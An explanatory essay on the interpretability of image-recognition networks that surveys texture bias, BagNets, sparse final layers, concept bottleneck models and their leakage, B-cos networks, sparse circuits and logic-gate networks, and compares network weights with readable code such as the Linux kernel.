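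The preference for texture depends heavily on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. They also tested networks that used only small patches of each picture and ignored how the patches were arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on normal ImageNet, but only 10.0% on the repainted version. Tiny patches of ImageNet-1k pictures evidently contain a great deal of information, and standard training does not discourage networks from using it.

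Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that texture is the right word. The repainted pictures kept some of the second object's colours and small shapes, and its texture often covered the background as well. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

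| | Texture smoothed away | Cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | Cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training did fairly well without texture but badly when the cuts broke up small shapes, such as parts of an outline, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The modern version has the same design and number of weights, so its better result comes from the training. But a few newer designs were as fragile as the ResNet-50 with basic training. CLIP learned from captions, and its results were close to people's throughout.

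Neural networks do differ from people, but less than the elephant-skinned cat suggests, and the difference isn't a fixed property of the networks. Small patches of a photograph contain information that any learning method could use. Local patterns are not necessarily harder to explain. A recogniser that only added up evidence from small patches might be easier to follow than one that used the whole shape, although its reasons would seem strange.

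### Inputs unlike any photograph

Training checks a network's answers only on the training photographs. On anything very different, the network still picks one of its thousand categories, because ImageNet-1k has no category for "none of these". The hand-written VISIONS program could report "no evidence" and leave part of a picture blank.

Geirhos and colleagues found that a network's answers can get worse well before the input looks like static. Their four networks correctly labelled objects photographed on a white background, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on a repainted version of ImageNet, while the same design trained on repainted pictures reached 79.0%.

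Chance has a larger effect on measures that training does not directly control. One example is certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which software can prove that no small change will alter the label. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, this share differed by as much as 83 percentage points among ten runs with different random seeds. Part of that gap may reflect how easy each network is to analyse, since a network can be stable even if the software cannot prove it.

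Other learned recognisers have the same problem. A Fisher-vector classifier, for example, also gives static a label that nobody chose. This matters less if the explanation covers only photographs, though an engineer would still have to decide what counts as a photograph.

### No names and no stated intentions

Programmers who write a recogniser by hand also leave information for people reading the code. In VISIONS, each kind of object had its own named schema, so when a house without shutters did not fit the house schema, the builders could find the rule responsible and see that it was too narrow.

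A well-written program is already divided into functions, with names that suggest what they do and comments or tests that record what they are supposed to do. Training a network produces none of these, so anyone who wants to explain the network has to do that work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test whether that account is right. A network does have layers and neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that these are poor places to divide it, because features spread across them and one neuron may belong to several features.

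The missing intentions are harder to replace than the missing names. A reader who finds a hand-written rule about shutters knows what its author was trying to do and can judge whether it works. The only aim anyone stated for AlexNet's weights was a low loss on the training photographs, so a reader who finds a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars can't use that aim to call it a mistake. The reader may not recognise the network's method either. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, trained on arithmetic rather than images, that used waves to do a kind of addition for which people would carry digits. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal workings.

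Classifiers learned from data, including Fisher-vector classifiers, lack stated intentions. With deep learning, the intermediate measurements lack them too, because they are learned rather than chosen by people. Researchers can name these measurements afterwards, as Network Dissection does, but a name may not make the calculation any clearer.

### Causes and remedies

| Source of difficulty | Cause | Belongs mainly to | Possible remedy |
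|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and polysemantic neurons | Training stores more features than there are neurons | Deep learning | Sparse autoencoders; adversarial training |
| Differences between runs | Many sets of weights work equally well, and chance picks one | Deep learning, and other learning methods to a lesser extent | Comparing features across several runs |
| Patterns people cannot see | They help to predict the labels | The data, with a possible contribution from superposition | Adversarial training, often at some cost in accuracy |
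| Reliance on texture and small shapes | Small patches contain much of the information needed | The data and the training procedure | Repainted training pictures; modern training |
| Arbitrary labels for unfamiliar inputs | Training checks only photographs from the thousand categories | Learning from data | Limiting the explanation to stated kinds of input; letting the program decline to answer |
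| No names, parts or stated intentions | Nobody writes them down | Learning from data; deep learning extends the problem to intermediate features | Naming features afterwards; training the network to use named ones |

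## Can a recogniser be built to be readable without losing accuracy?

If people could follow a recogniser that matched ordinary networks on the same thousand categories, most of the difficulty of explaining ordinary networks would come from how people make them rather than from the task itself. Since 2019, several groups have built recognisers with one stage that people can follow, and most of these lost between zero and five percentage points of accuracy. None lets a person follow every step from pixels to label for photographs in general.

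### Votes from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed a ResNet-50 so that it scores small patches of a photograph separately. They called the result a BagNet. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features, and a weighted sum of these gives a score for every category. The program then averages the scores over all N patches:

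score = (1/N) · Σ (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈)

Here the h's are one patch's features and the v's are the category's weights. The position of a patch makes no difference, so a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet only adds up the evidence from each patch of the image, so anyone can see exactly how much each patch contributed. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. In one photograph of a cleaver, the edges of some cucumber pieces looked so much like a green apple that the network labelled the image "Granny Smith".

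A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16 and about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A BagNet using patches of 17 by 17 pixels reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

How the network processes each patch is still hard to explain. A 33-by-33 patch enters the network as 3,267 numbers, far fewer than the 150,528 in a whole photograph, but a deep network still turns them into features. A person can see that the fingers counted towards "tench", but not how the network recognised fingers. Brendel and Bethge claim only that people can follow how the network combines the patches.

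They also tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. VGG-16's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, and parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart had little effect on each other's contribution to the score. A sum over patches therefore approximates VGG-16 fairly well, but it is less accurate for deeper and more accurate networks because they combine distant parts more.

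### A few dozen features for each category

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the deep part of a ResNet-50 alone and simplified its last layer. That layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 categories, which takes about two million weights. They trained it again with an added penalty on the weights β:

penalty = λ · [ (1 − α)/2 · Σβ² + α · Σ|β| ]

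The second sum pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more weights. With only 20 to 30 features left for each category, the network's top-1 accuracy was 72.24%, compared with 74.03% for the full layer.

Wong and colleagues then kept only the ten largest weights for each category. Accuracy fell only to 69.78% with the sparse layer, but to 58.46% with the full layer. When they removed those ten weights, accuracy was 10.84% with the sparse layer and 55.22% with the full layer. A list of ten main reasons would therefore explain the sparse layer's decisions fairly well, but the full layer's poorly.

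People could also predict the network's output better with the sparse layer. Participants saw pictures of five features that counted towards an unnamed category, with their weights, and picked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that category. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the full layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

A reader still has to work out what the features are, and about 23 million weights compute them. For the category "quill", the sparse layer used features that seemed to respond to feathery textures and to a glass bottle in the background. The researchers took their pictures of these features from an adversarially trained network, because pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to make out. With a sparse last layer, the adversarially trained network was 59.99% accurate, so getting clearer features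 lowered accuracy by another twelve points.

### Decisions through named concepts

A few dozen features would be easier to check if each had a name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first score concepts people have specified, such as whether a bird's wings are red, and then work out the label from those scores alone. If a score is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the label changes. The tests used knee X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species.

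Concept bottleneck networks needed training pictures with concept labels, which ImageNet-1k does not have. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for these labels by using CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to estimate how well each concept fits each photograph. This produced the first concept bottleneck network for ImageNet, which was about 72% accurate, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

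*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) describes a way to turn an existing recogniser into a concept bottleneck without CLIP. The method uses a text encoder, a program that converts phrases into lists of numbers so that phrases with related meanings get similar lists. A small added network converts the recogniser's features for a photograph into a list of the same kind. Training makes that list resemble the one for "an image of a goldfish" when the original recogniser gives "goldfish" a high score. The system can then compare the photograph's list with the list for any other word.

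The concepts are the 20,000 most common English words, excluding the category's own name, its synonyms and broader terms such as "fish". A word's score is its similarity to the photograph, and its weight for a category is its similarity to the category's name. For each category, the program multiplies each word's score by its weight and adds up the products.

Suppose the photograph shows a goldfish, and there are only four concepts and two categories. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

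| Concept | Score for the photograph | Weight for "goldfish" | Weight for "tench" | Adds to "goldfish" | Adds to "tench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fins | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| orange | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| aquarium | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| river | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | 1.15 | 0.54 |

The label is "goldfish", mainly because of "orange" and "aquarium". The fins make no difference, because they add the same amount to both categories.

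Now suppose the fish is really a tench in a river, and the evening light made it look orange. A person could lower "orange" to 0.1 and "aquarium" to 0, and raise "river" to 0.8. The totals would become 0.52 for "goldfish" and 0.79 for "tench", so the label would change. With 20,000 words the arithmetic is the same, but a few prominent words may account for only a small part of the total, as with the ten main features of the full layer.

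Matching a recogniser to the text encoder lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. For one version of a network called ConvNeXt V2, accuracy fell from 87.50% to 87.34%. These figures are for the recogniser before its decisions pass through the concepts. Sammani and colleagues also report that their concept bottlenecks are more accurate than earlier ones based on CLIP.

### What a concept score contains

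A reader can easily check the sums in the table, but not the scores that go into them. A deep network produced the 0.8 for "orange", and its calculation is as hard to follow as ever. Although the score is named "orange", it may depend on more than how orange the fish is.

Researchers call one form of this problem leakage. A concept score is a number rather than a yes or no, so it can contain information that its name does not suggest. A network might score "orange" at 0.81 for goldfish and 0.83 for orange birds, and the final sum could use that difference even though a person would read both scores as "orange".

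The way people label concepts can encourage this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that in the bird collection, every training photograph of a species has the same labels for all 112 concepts. A photograph can therefore be labelled "red wings" even if the wings aren't visible. To match that label, the network has to recognise the species from something else and infer the wing colour, which is the reverse of how the design is meant to work. The paper's training also gave errors in the bird concepts a weight of only 0.01, so it did little to correct them.

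Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report a more striking test. They replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and concept bottlenecks of a common type still got more than 85% of labels right on a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. The reason is simple algebra. In these designs, one table of weights W₁ turns the network's features f into concept scores, and a second table W₂ turns the scores into category scores:

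category scores = W₂(W₁f) = (W₂W₁)f = Wf

The two tables are equivalent to a single table W that goes straight from features to categories. With enough concepts, training can reach the same W whatever the concepts are, so their names don't matter.

Sammani and colleagues' method does not train the second table, but their own formula points to a similar weakness. Write g for the photograph's list of numbers, C for the table of the words' lists, and U for the table of the category names' lists. Then

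category scores = g · (CᵀC) · Uᵀ

The words affect the label only through CᵀC, which records how the entries in their lists vary together. Sammani and colleagues note that if CᵀC were the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, the formula would reduce to the classifier without concepts. CᵀC would be close to a multiple of the identity for a large set of strings whose lists pointed evenly in all directions, so twenty thousand meaningless strings of that kind would give nearly the same labels as no concepts. The lists for real words are less evenly spread, so the choice of words has some effect, but accuracy alone cannot show that the words describe what the network detects.

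Tapli and colleagues propose several repairs. They put a step that replaces negative values with zero inside the concept stage, so that the tables no longer collapse into one. To recover accuracy, they train the concept bottleneck to imitate an ordinary classifier. They also check a list of concepts before training, by turning each photograph's concept scores into probabilities c′ with the softmax and computing their entropy:

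H = −Σ c′ₖ log c′ₖ

The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and high if all of them score about the same. High entropy can therefore reveal a list of concepts that has nothing to do with the pictures. But low entropy doesn't show that the "orange" score measures orangeness, because a score that really detected aquariums could stand out just as clearly.

Using fewer concepts leaves less room for leakage. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) selects a small set of concepts for each task. It matched the original opaque network on most of six collections, came within two points of it on a set of dogs and a set of skin conditions, and did better on 102 kinds of flower. These tasks are all much smaller than ImageNet-1k. Ten yes-or-no concepts are in principle enough to separate a thousand categories, but it may be hard to tell 120 breeds of dog apart using only concepts that people have words for.

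### An exact summary of one decision

B-cos networks leave out named concepts and change the basic arithmetic instead. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum depends on the size of its list of inputs x and its list of weights w, and on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they have exactly the same pattern. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, scale the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiply by the cosine again:

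output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

B is usually 2. If two inputs of length 1 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of length 1, an ordinary neuron outputs 0.9 and 0.3, while a B-cos neuron outputs 0.81 and 0.09. The B-cos neuron produces its largest output only when the input has the same pattern as the weights, so training tends to make the weights resemble patterns in the photographs.

For any one photograph, the cosines are fixed numbers. Each layer then multiplies its input by a table, and all these tables combine into one, W(x):

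category scores = W(x) · x

Many ordinary networks have a similar summary, but it usually looks like noise and omits the constants that the neurons add. Böhle and colleagues removed those constants, so the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the score. The part of W(x) for the winning category often looks like the object when shown as a picture.

The effect on ImageNet-1k accuracy varied a great deal:

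| Network | B-cos version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, longer training | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Smallest plain vision transformer | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Large vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.8% | 77.9% |

The longer training procedure had been carefully tuned for the ordinary ConvNeXt, and the researchers expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version.

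To test the summaries, they arranged nine photographs of different categories in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each category fell on the right photograph. The share was 90.2% for the B-cos ResNet-50, compared with 26.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 using integrated gradients, a common method of making saliency maps.

A faithful summary can still be confusing. Some B-cos networks used the edge of the picture to raise the scores of all thousand categories, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The summaries correctly showed this as bright borders around every photograph, but did little to show what a category looked like. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target so that the networks would use evidence in favour of the right category.

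The summary also changes with every photograph. It can help explain why the network labelled a particular husky a "transverse flute", because it shows which pixels counted and by how much. An engineer who needs to predict the result for the next husky would have to know how the network computes W(x), which still involves all the layers.

Engineers no longer need to train B-cos networks from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert a finished network by removing the constants, raising B and training a little further. In one test, a converted ResNet-18 reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the original, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. Conversion matched the accuracy of B-cos training from scratch 4.7 times faster for one network and nine times faster for another. However, the most accurate B-cos networks in the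 table reach only about 80%, while the best ordinary recognisers had passed 90% by 2022.

### Networks with few connections

All these designs leave millions of weights tangled together. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this, but in language models rather than recognisers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to mix several features, which is how superposition makes ordinary networks hard to read.

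The researchers gave the models twenty simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. When the models predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models.

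The circuit for quotation marks has twelve parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. A later stage finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Understanding a circuit like this took about a day's work.

Another circuit computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

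If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves on both counts, but it takes more computing to train. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has interpreted large parts of these models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers says that neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

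The circuits may also be less faithful to the full model than they look. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which sentences about boys had to continue with "is" and sentences about girls with "when", compared with about ten parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Some neurons also did a different job in the isolated circuit than in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the method of finding circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

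Nobody appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment for vision. The closest work is Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which removed weights from vision transformers already trained on ImageNet-1k. Before this, the main network was 83.7% accurate, and the circuit for one category contained on average 15.0% of the network's 74,160 parts, or about 11,000. After Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the rest, the circuits were slightly larger, at 15.6% to 15.9%. Removing 90% also lowered accuracy by about twenty percentage points.

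The network seems to depend on these circuits. Deleting 70% of the weights without retraining lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought that accuracy back to 92%.

Zhang suggests that training determines how a network's calculation is organised, so deleting weights afterwards is too late to simplify it. Training the same design with sparse weights from the start would test this. If vision needs a similar amount of extra computing, the experiment is practical for a small recogniser. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two graphics processors in 2012. One modern processor is well over a hundred times as fast as one of those, so it could do even a thousand times as much computing in about four months.

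## Would the same knowledge be easier to understand as written code?

Even the most readable of these recognisers keep most of what they have learned in weights. A recogniser made from rules, logic or diagrams of probabilities might still be hard to explain. These forms look much easier to follow, but the examples people have in mind are usually tiny, and someone has given every part an English name. A recogniser for a thousand kinds of object would be large, and if a program had learned it from photographs, its parts would have no names.

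### A sprinkler without labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that such models look readable because of labels that play no part in the mathematics. The example is a small diagram of cause and effect in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

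Suppose the model uses these invented numbers: on a summer day, the sprinkler has a 50% chance of being on, rain has a 20% chance, and either is certain to wet the pavement. The pavement stays dry only if neither happens, so the chance that it is wet is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the chance of rain from 20% to 0.2/0.6, or 33%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance returns to 20%, because the sprinkler already explains the water. A sensible person would reason the same way, which makes the model look easy to understand.

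A computer would do this calculation without using the words. Wentworth replaces them with random strings and points out that the same mathematics could describe a person's sleep:

| Symbol | Pavement | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| A | Season | Season |
| B | Sprinkler on | Bedroom too warm |
| C | Rain | No exercise |
| D | Wet pavement | Bad night |
| E | Slippery pavement | Unproductive day |

Without labels, a reader can see only that B and C depend on A, that D depends on B and C, and that E depends on D. Seeing D raises the chance of C from 20% to 33%, and also seeing B lowers it back to 20%. The numbers are the same as before, but the reader can no longer tell whether they are about weather or sleep.

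Wentworth accepts that a model of pavements was never meant to explain what "rain" refers to, but argues that interpretability is about matching the parts of a system to things in the world. If part of a logical model is labelled "tree", someone still has to check that it tracks trees, which is no easier than checking a neuron. Wentworth suggests we are lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they understand an unlabelled neuron just by looking at it.

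McDermott (1976) made this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) contrasts such names with a neutral one like G0034. Some of the concept bottlenecks described earlier have the same problem, since they still got most labels right after researchers replaced their concepts with terms from Roman law.

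Labels are still useful when the person who designed a part also named it, as in the hand-written vision programs of the 1980s. The name records what the part is for, so a reader knows at once what to test. Wentworth's argument is much stronger against names that someone gave to a part without building it to match.

### Five parts or a trillion

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that its title was too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for some task and deep learning needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to understand. With only five symbols and five arrows, a patient person might even work out what the unlabelled sprinkler diagram describes. But if the probabilistic model needs a trillion numbers and deep learning needs a quadrillion, nobody can understand either.

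Another reader replied that flexible probabilistic models generally need about as many numbers as neural networks. They need far fewer only if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything worth finding. Neither condition seems to hold for photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The large Fisher-vector classifiers, for example, used no deep learning but were bigger than AlexNet.

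Some researchers have trained recognisers made only of logic gates, which let us see what learned logic looks like. A gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output, such as "yes if both inputs are yes". There are 16 possible gates. During training, each position in the network holds a weighted mixture of all 16, so that the program can adjust the weights gradually. Afterwards, the program keeps only the gate with the largest weight at each position.

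*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) describes a recogniser that reached 86.29% accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with 61 million logic gates, about as many as AlexNet has weights. The researchers designed it to be fast rather than readable. It is easy to say exactly what each gate does, but the number of gates makes the whole recogniser hard to understand.

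Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, tested a program on up to 1,000 ImageNet categories, with the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It first checks whether each colour value is above a quarter, a half and three quarters of the maximum, which gives 9,216 yes-or-no answers. After six layers, each final gate depends on at most 64 of those answers, through at most 63 gates. Each category has its own large group of final gates, and its score is the number that output "yes". A person could work through the gates leading to one of these outputs in an afternoon. They might learn that it is "yes" if one pixel is fairly red and another is not very blue, or if some further combination holds, but this would teach them little about how to recognise a leopard.

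These networks came close to a small ordinary network for up to about 100 categories, but none matched it beyond that. Adding more gates side by side may not help much. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that as they widened a network for CIFAR-10, its groups of gates became more alike and its accuracy levelled off. Sending each picture to a specialised group of gates worked better, but a reader would then also have to understand the gates that choose the group.

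### Who would type in the facts?

These logic networks learned from data, but people could instead write the knowledge down themselves, with names and comments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would help. In the discussion of Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), he asks whether the source code of an advanced AI system would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". If it did, the code would be enormously long, because there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and black ones look different when muddy. Otherwise, the code would have to learn such facts. It might then be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3, and nobody could read what GPT-3 had learned.

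The best-known attempt to type in the facts is Cyc. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team entered tens of millions of statements in a formal logical language over the following decades. Most are easy to read one at a time, but nobody could read them all, and the answer to a question may depend on a chain of statements that no one planned. Even a complete Cyc would be of limited use to an object recogniser, because it could contain the fact that tyres are usually black without containing any way to find a tyre in a photograph.

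Byrnes is talking about an AI system with general knowledge of the world. A recogniser as accurate as AlexNet needs no more than half a million bytes of information, about as much as 50,000 lines of ordinary code, which a person could read in a few months. But nobody knows how to turn those bytes into statements about tyres.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous 1a3orn (2023) goes further than Byrnes and argues that the difficulty has almost nothing to do with deep learning. The title refers to a common complaint, especially from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI systems consist of huge tables of numbers that nobody understands. 1a3orn replies that any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to understand at first, because it would have to represent so much about the world. Among systems made of many simple connected units, these tables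 may be the easiest kind to study. In a brain, by contrast, cells fire at different times, and it is hard to read the strength of even one connection.

That prediction is plausible, but 1a3orn offers no rival model to compare with GPT-4. "Almost nothing" is probably too strong, because OpenAI's language models with few connections had much smaller circuits for simple tasks than equally capable ordinary models.

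One reader pointed out a tension in the essay. If researchers fully understood a group of neurons, they could replace it with ordinary code without changing the network's behaviour, as Olah roughly did with his hand-written curve detectors. If they could do this for the whole network, readable code for the same job would exist, so why not look for that code directly?

1a3orn answers that a program can exist in a form that is practically impossible to find. A network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, as AlexNet's do, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. Each neuron is either on or off, so n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about a billion for thirty neurons, and the tree may need a branch for each one. Searching for the tree directly might never succeed, whereas training produces the network in days.

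The reader's side also had some evidence, since programmers hand-wrote fairly good rules for judging chess positions before neural networks took over. Nobody knows how far that work would have gone if it had continued. But those programmers could name what they were measuring, such as the number of pieces on each side, while people often can't name what they use to tell two breeds of dog apart.

### Building a recogniser to be read

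Several people answered Byrnes that his two options leave something out, because it also matters how people build a system.

Engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how they write it so that they can prove it secure, rather than trying to secure an arbitrary program afterwards. For example, it is easy to write a program that will certainly stop, but nobody can tell whether some programs found on the internet ever will. Even a very short program can be hard to analyse. The Collatz procedure repeatedly halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. This takes a few lines of code, yet by 2025 mathematicians had not proved that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Limiting a program's inputs can help as much as limiting its code, though. Mathematicians had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which covers all those that fit in a computer's usual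 64 bits.

Restrictions of this kind might let an engineer prove useful facts about an object recogniser, such as that no small change to a photograph alters the label, or that the program ignores the borders of the picture. The engineer could not prove that it recognises leopards, because that proof would need an exact statement of what counts as a leopard in an array of pixels, and anyone who had such a statement would already have the recogniser.

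The other suggestion was to design a learning program that stores its concepts in a known format. People would not write or even read most of the concepts, but they would know where each one was and how the program used it. A recogniser could keep one record for each kind of object, listing its parts, their usual colours and how they fit together. Someone who wanted to know why a husky got the label "transverse flute" could look up the record for flutes.

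This would be a real improvement on a network in which all thousand categories share most of the weights. But a reader can know the format of a record without understanding its contents. Every weight in a Fisher-vector classifier, for example, has a fixed place and a definition, yet the weights are nearly useless to a reader. Separate records would also repeat whatever the categories have in common, such as the fur of 120 breeds of dog. Wyeth observes that anything compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, and suspects that even an elegant learning program would end up looking that way. If so, people who want readable records would have to accept a longer program.

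Some of the replies would let the system's knowledge of the world stay unreadable, as long as people understood how it used that knowledge to make decisions. But a recogniser makes its decision just by picking the highest score, so nearly everything that needs explaining is in the knowledge.

### Forty-three million lines

Software engineers already work on code that is too long for anyone to know in full. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its design to the processor, and its neurons' outputs to the computer's memory. A compiled program is the version that a computer runs, and it normally lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave its parts. Programmers write a readable version of ordinary software first, whereas training goes straight from a goal to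 the weights. Olah's *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the aim of the field as producing something like the missing source code. He thinks this is probably harder, for any interesting network, than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. The technology writer sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (2026), counted 43,179,595 lines in the development version of June 2026, including about 32.4 million lines of code and 4.9 million of comments. The total was more than half a million lines higher than in the previous version. Reading every line at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. Corbet (2026), who reports on kernel development for the news site LWN, counted 2,362 contributors to version 7.0.

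The kernel's source files take up about 1.6 billion bytes, roughly 3,400 times the size of the compressed SqueezeNet. Even at a tenth of that size, they would still be several hundred times as large as SqueezeNet. Yet thousands of people can repair and extend the kernel, while nobody can do the same to SqueezeNet by reading its weights. So size can't be the main reason that small recognisers are unreadable.

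Names are a large part of the difference. Olah's example is the instruction y = x + 5, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. People who reverse-engineer a compiled program have to work out which pieces of memory hold a single variable, and then what it stands for. In a network, even the first step is hard when a neuron responds to both cats and cars. Once researchers have names for some neurons, they can start to read the weights between them as instructions, such as "look for windows above wheels" in InceptionV1's car detector.

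The kernel also consists of modules, and a programmer can usually understand one without the others. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half the code is drivers, each of which lets the kernel use a particular kind of hardware. Someone repairing a sound card driver has to know the rules for connecting it to the rest of the kernel, but can ignore the 6.35 million lines for AMD's graphics cards. Olah considers modules less important than variables. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he finds the idea of a program without meaningful variables "terrifying".

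Good code can also be read a few lines at a time. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) starts from the expectation that people can keep about five variables and their values in mind at once, based on earlier memory experiments. Programmers can write short functions that stay near that limit. A neuron in one of AlexNet's later layers, however, adds up 4,096 inputs, and a reader has no obvious reason to ignore any of them.

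Tests also help, because each one specifies what one part of a program should do with a given input, and a computer can run thousands of them after every change. Recognisers are tested too, but usually only on whether they give a photograph the right label, and a single neuron has no stated purpose to test.

Together, these habits make names in the kernel more reliable than Wentworth's labels. If a function called "read_temperature" returned the speed of a fan, code that relied on it would go wrong, and someone would probably notice. The habits don't prevent every mistake. A security flaw called Dirty COW remained in the kernel's memory code from 2007 until 2016, although anyone could read that code. The flaw depended on the exact timing of two operations that looked harmless separately.

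An object recogniser might not divide as neatly as the kernel. A computer without an AMD graphics card never runs AMD's driver, but SqueezeNet uses nearly every weight to label every photograph. So rewriting the network as code would make it much easier to read only if the code also separated the features that matter for leopards from those that matter for manhole covers.

### From weights back to code

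In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned some very small transformers into short programs. These were language-type models trained on simple tasks with strings of symbols, and nobody appears to have done the same for an object recogniser.

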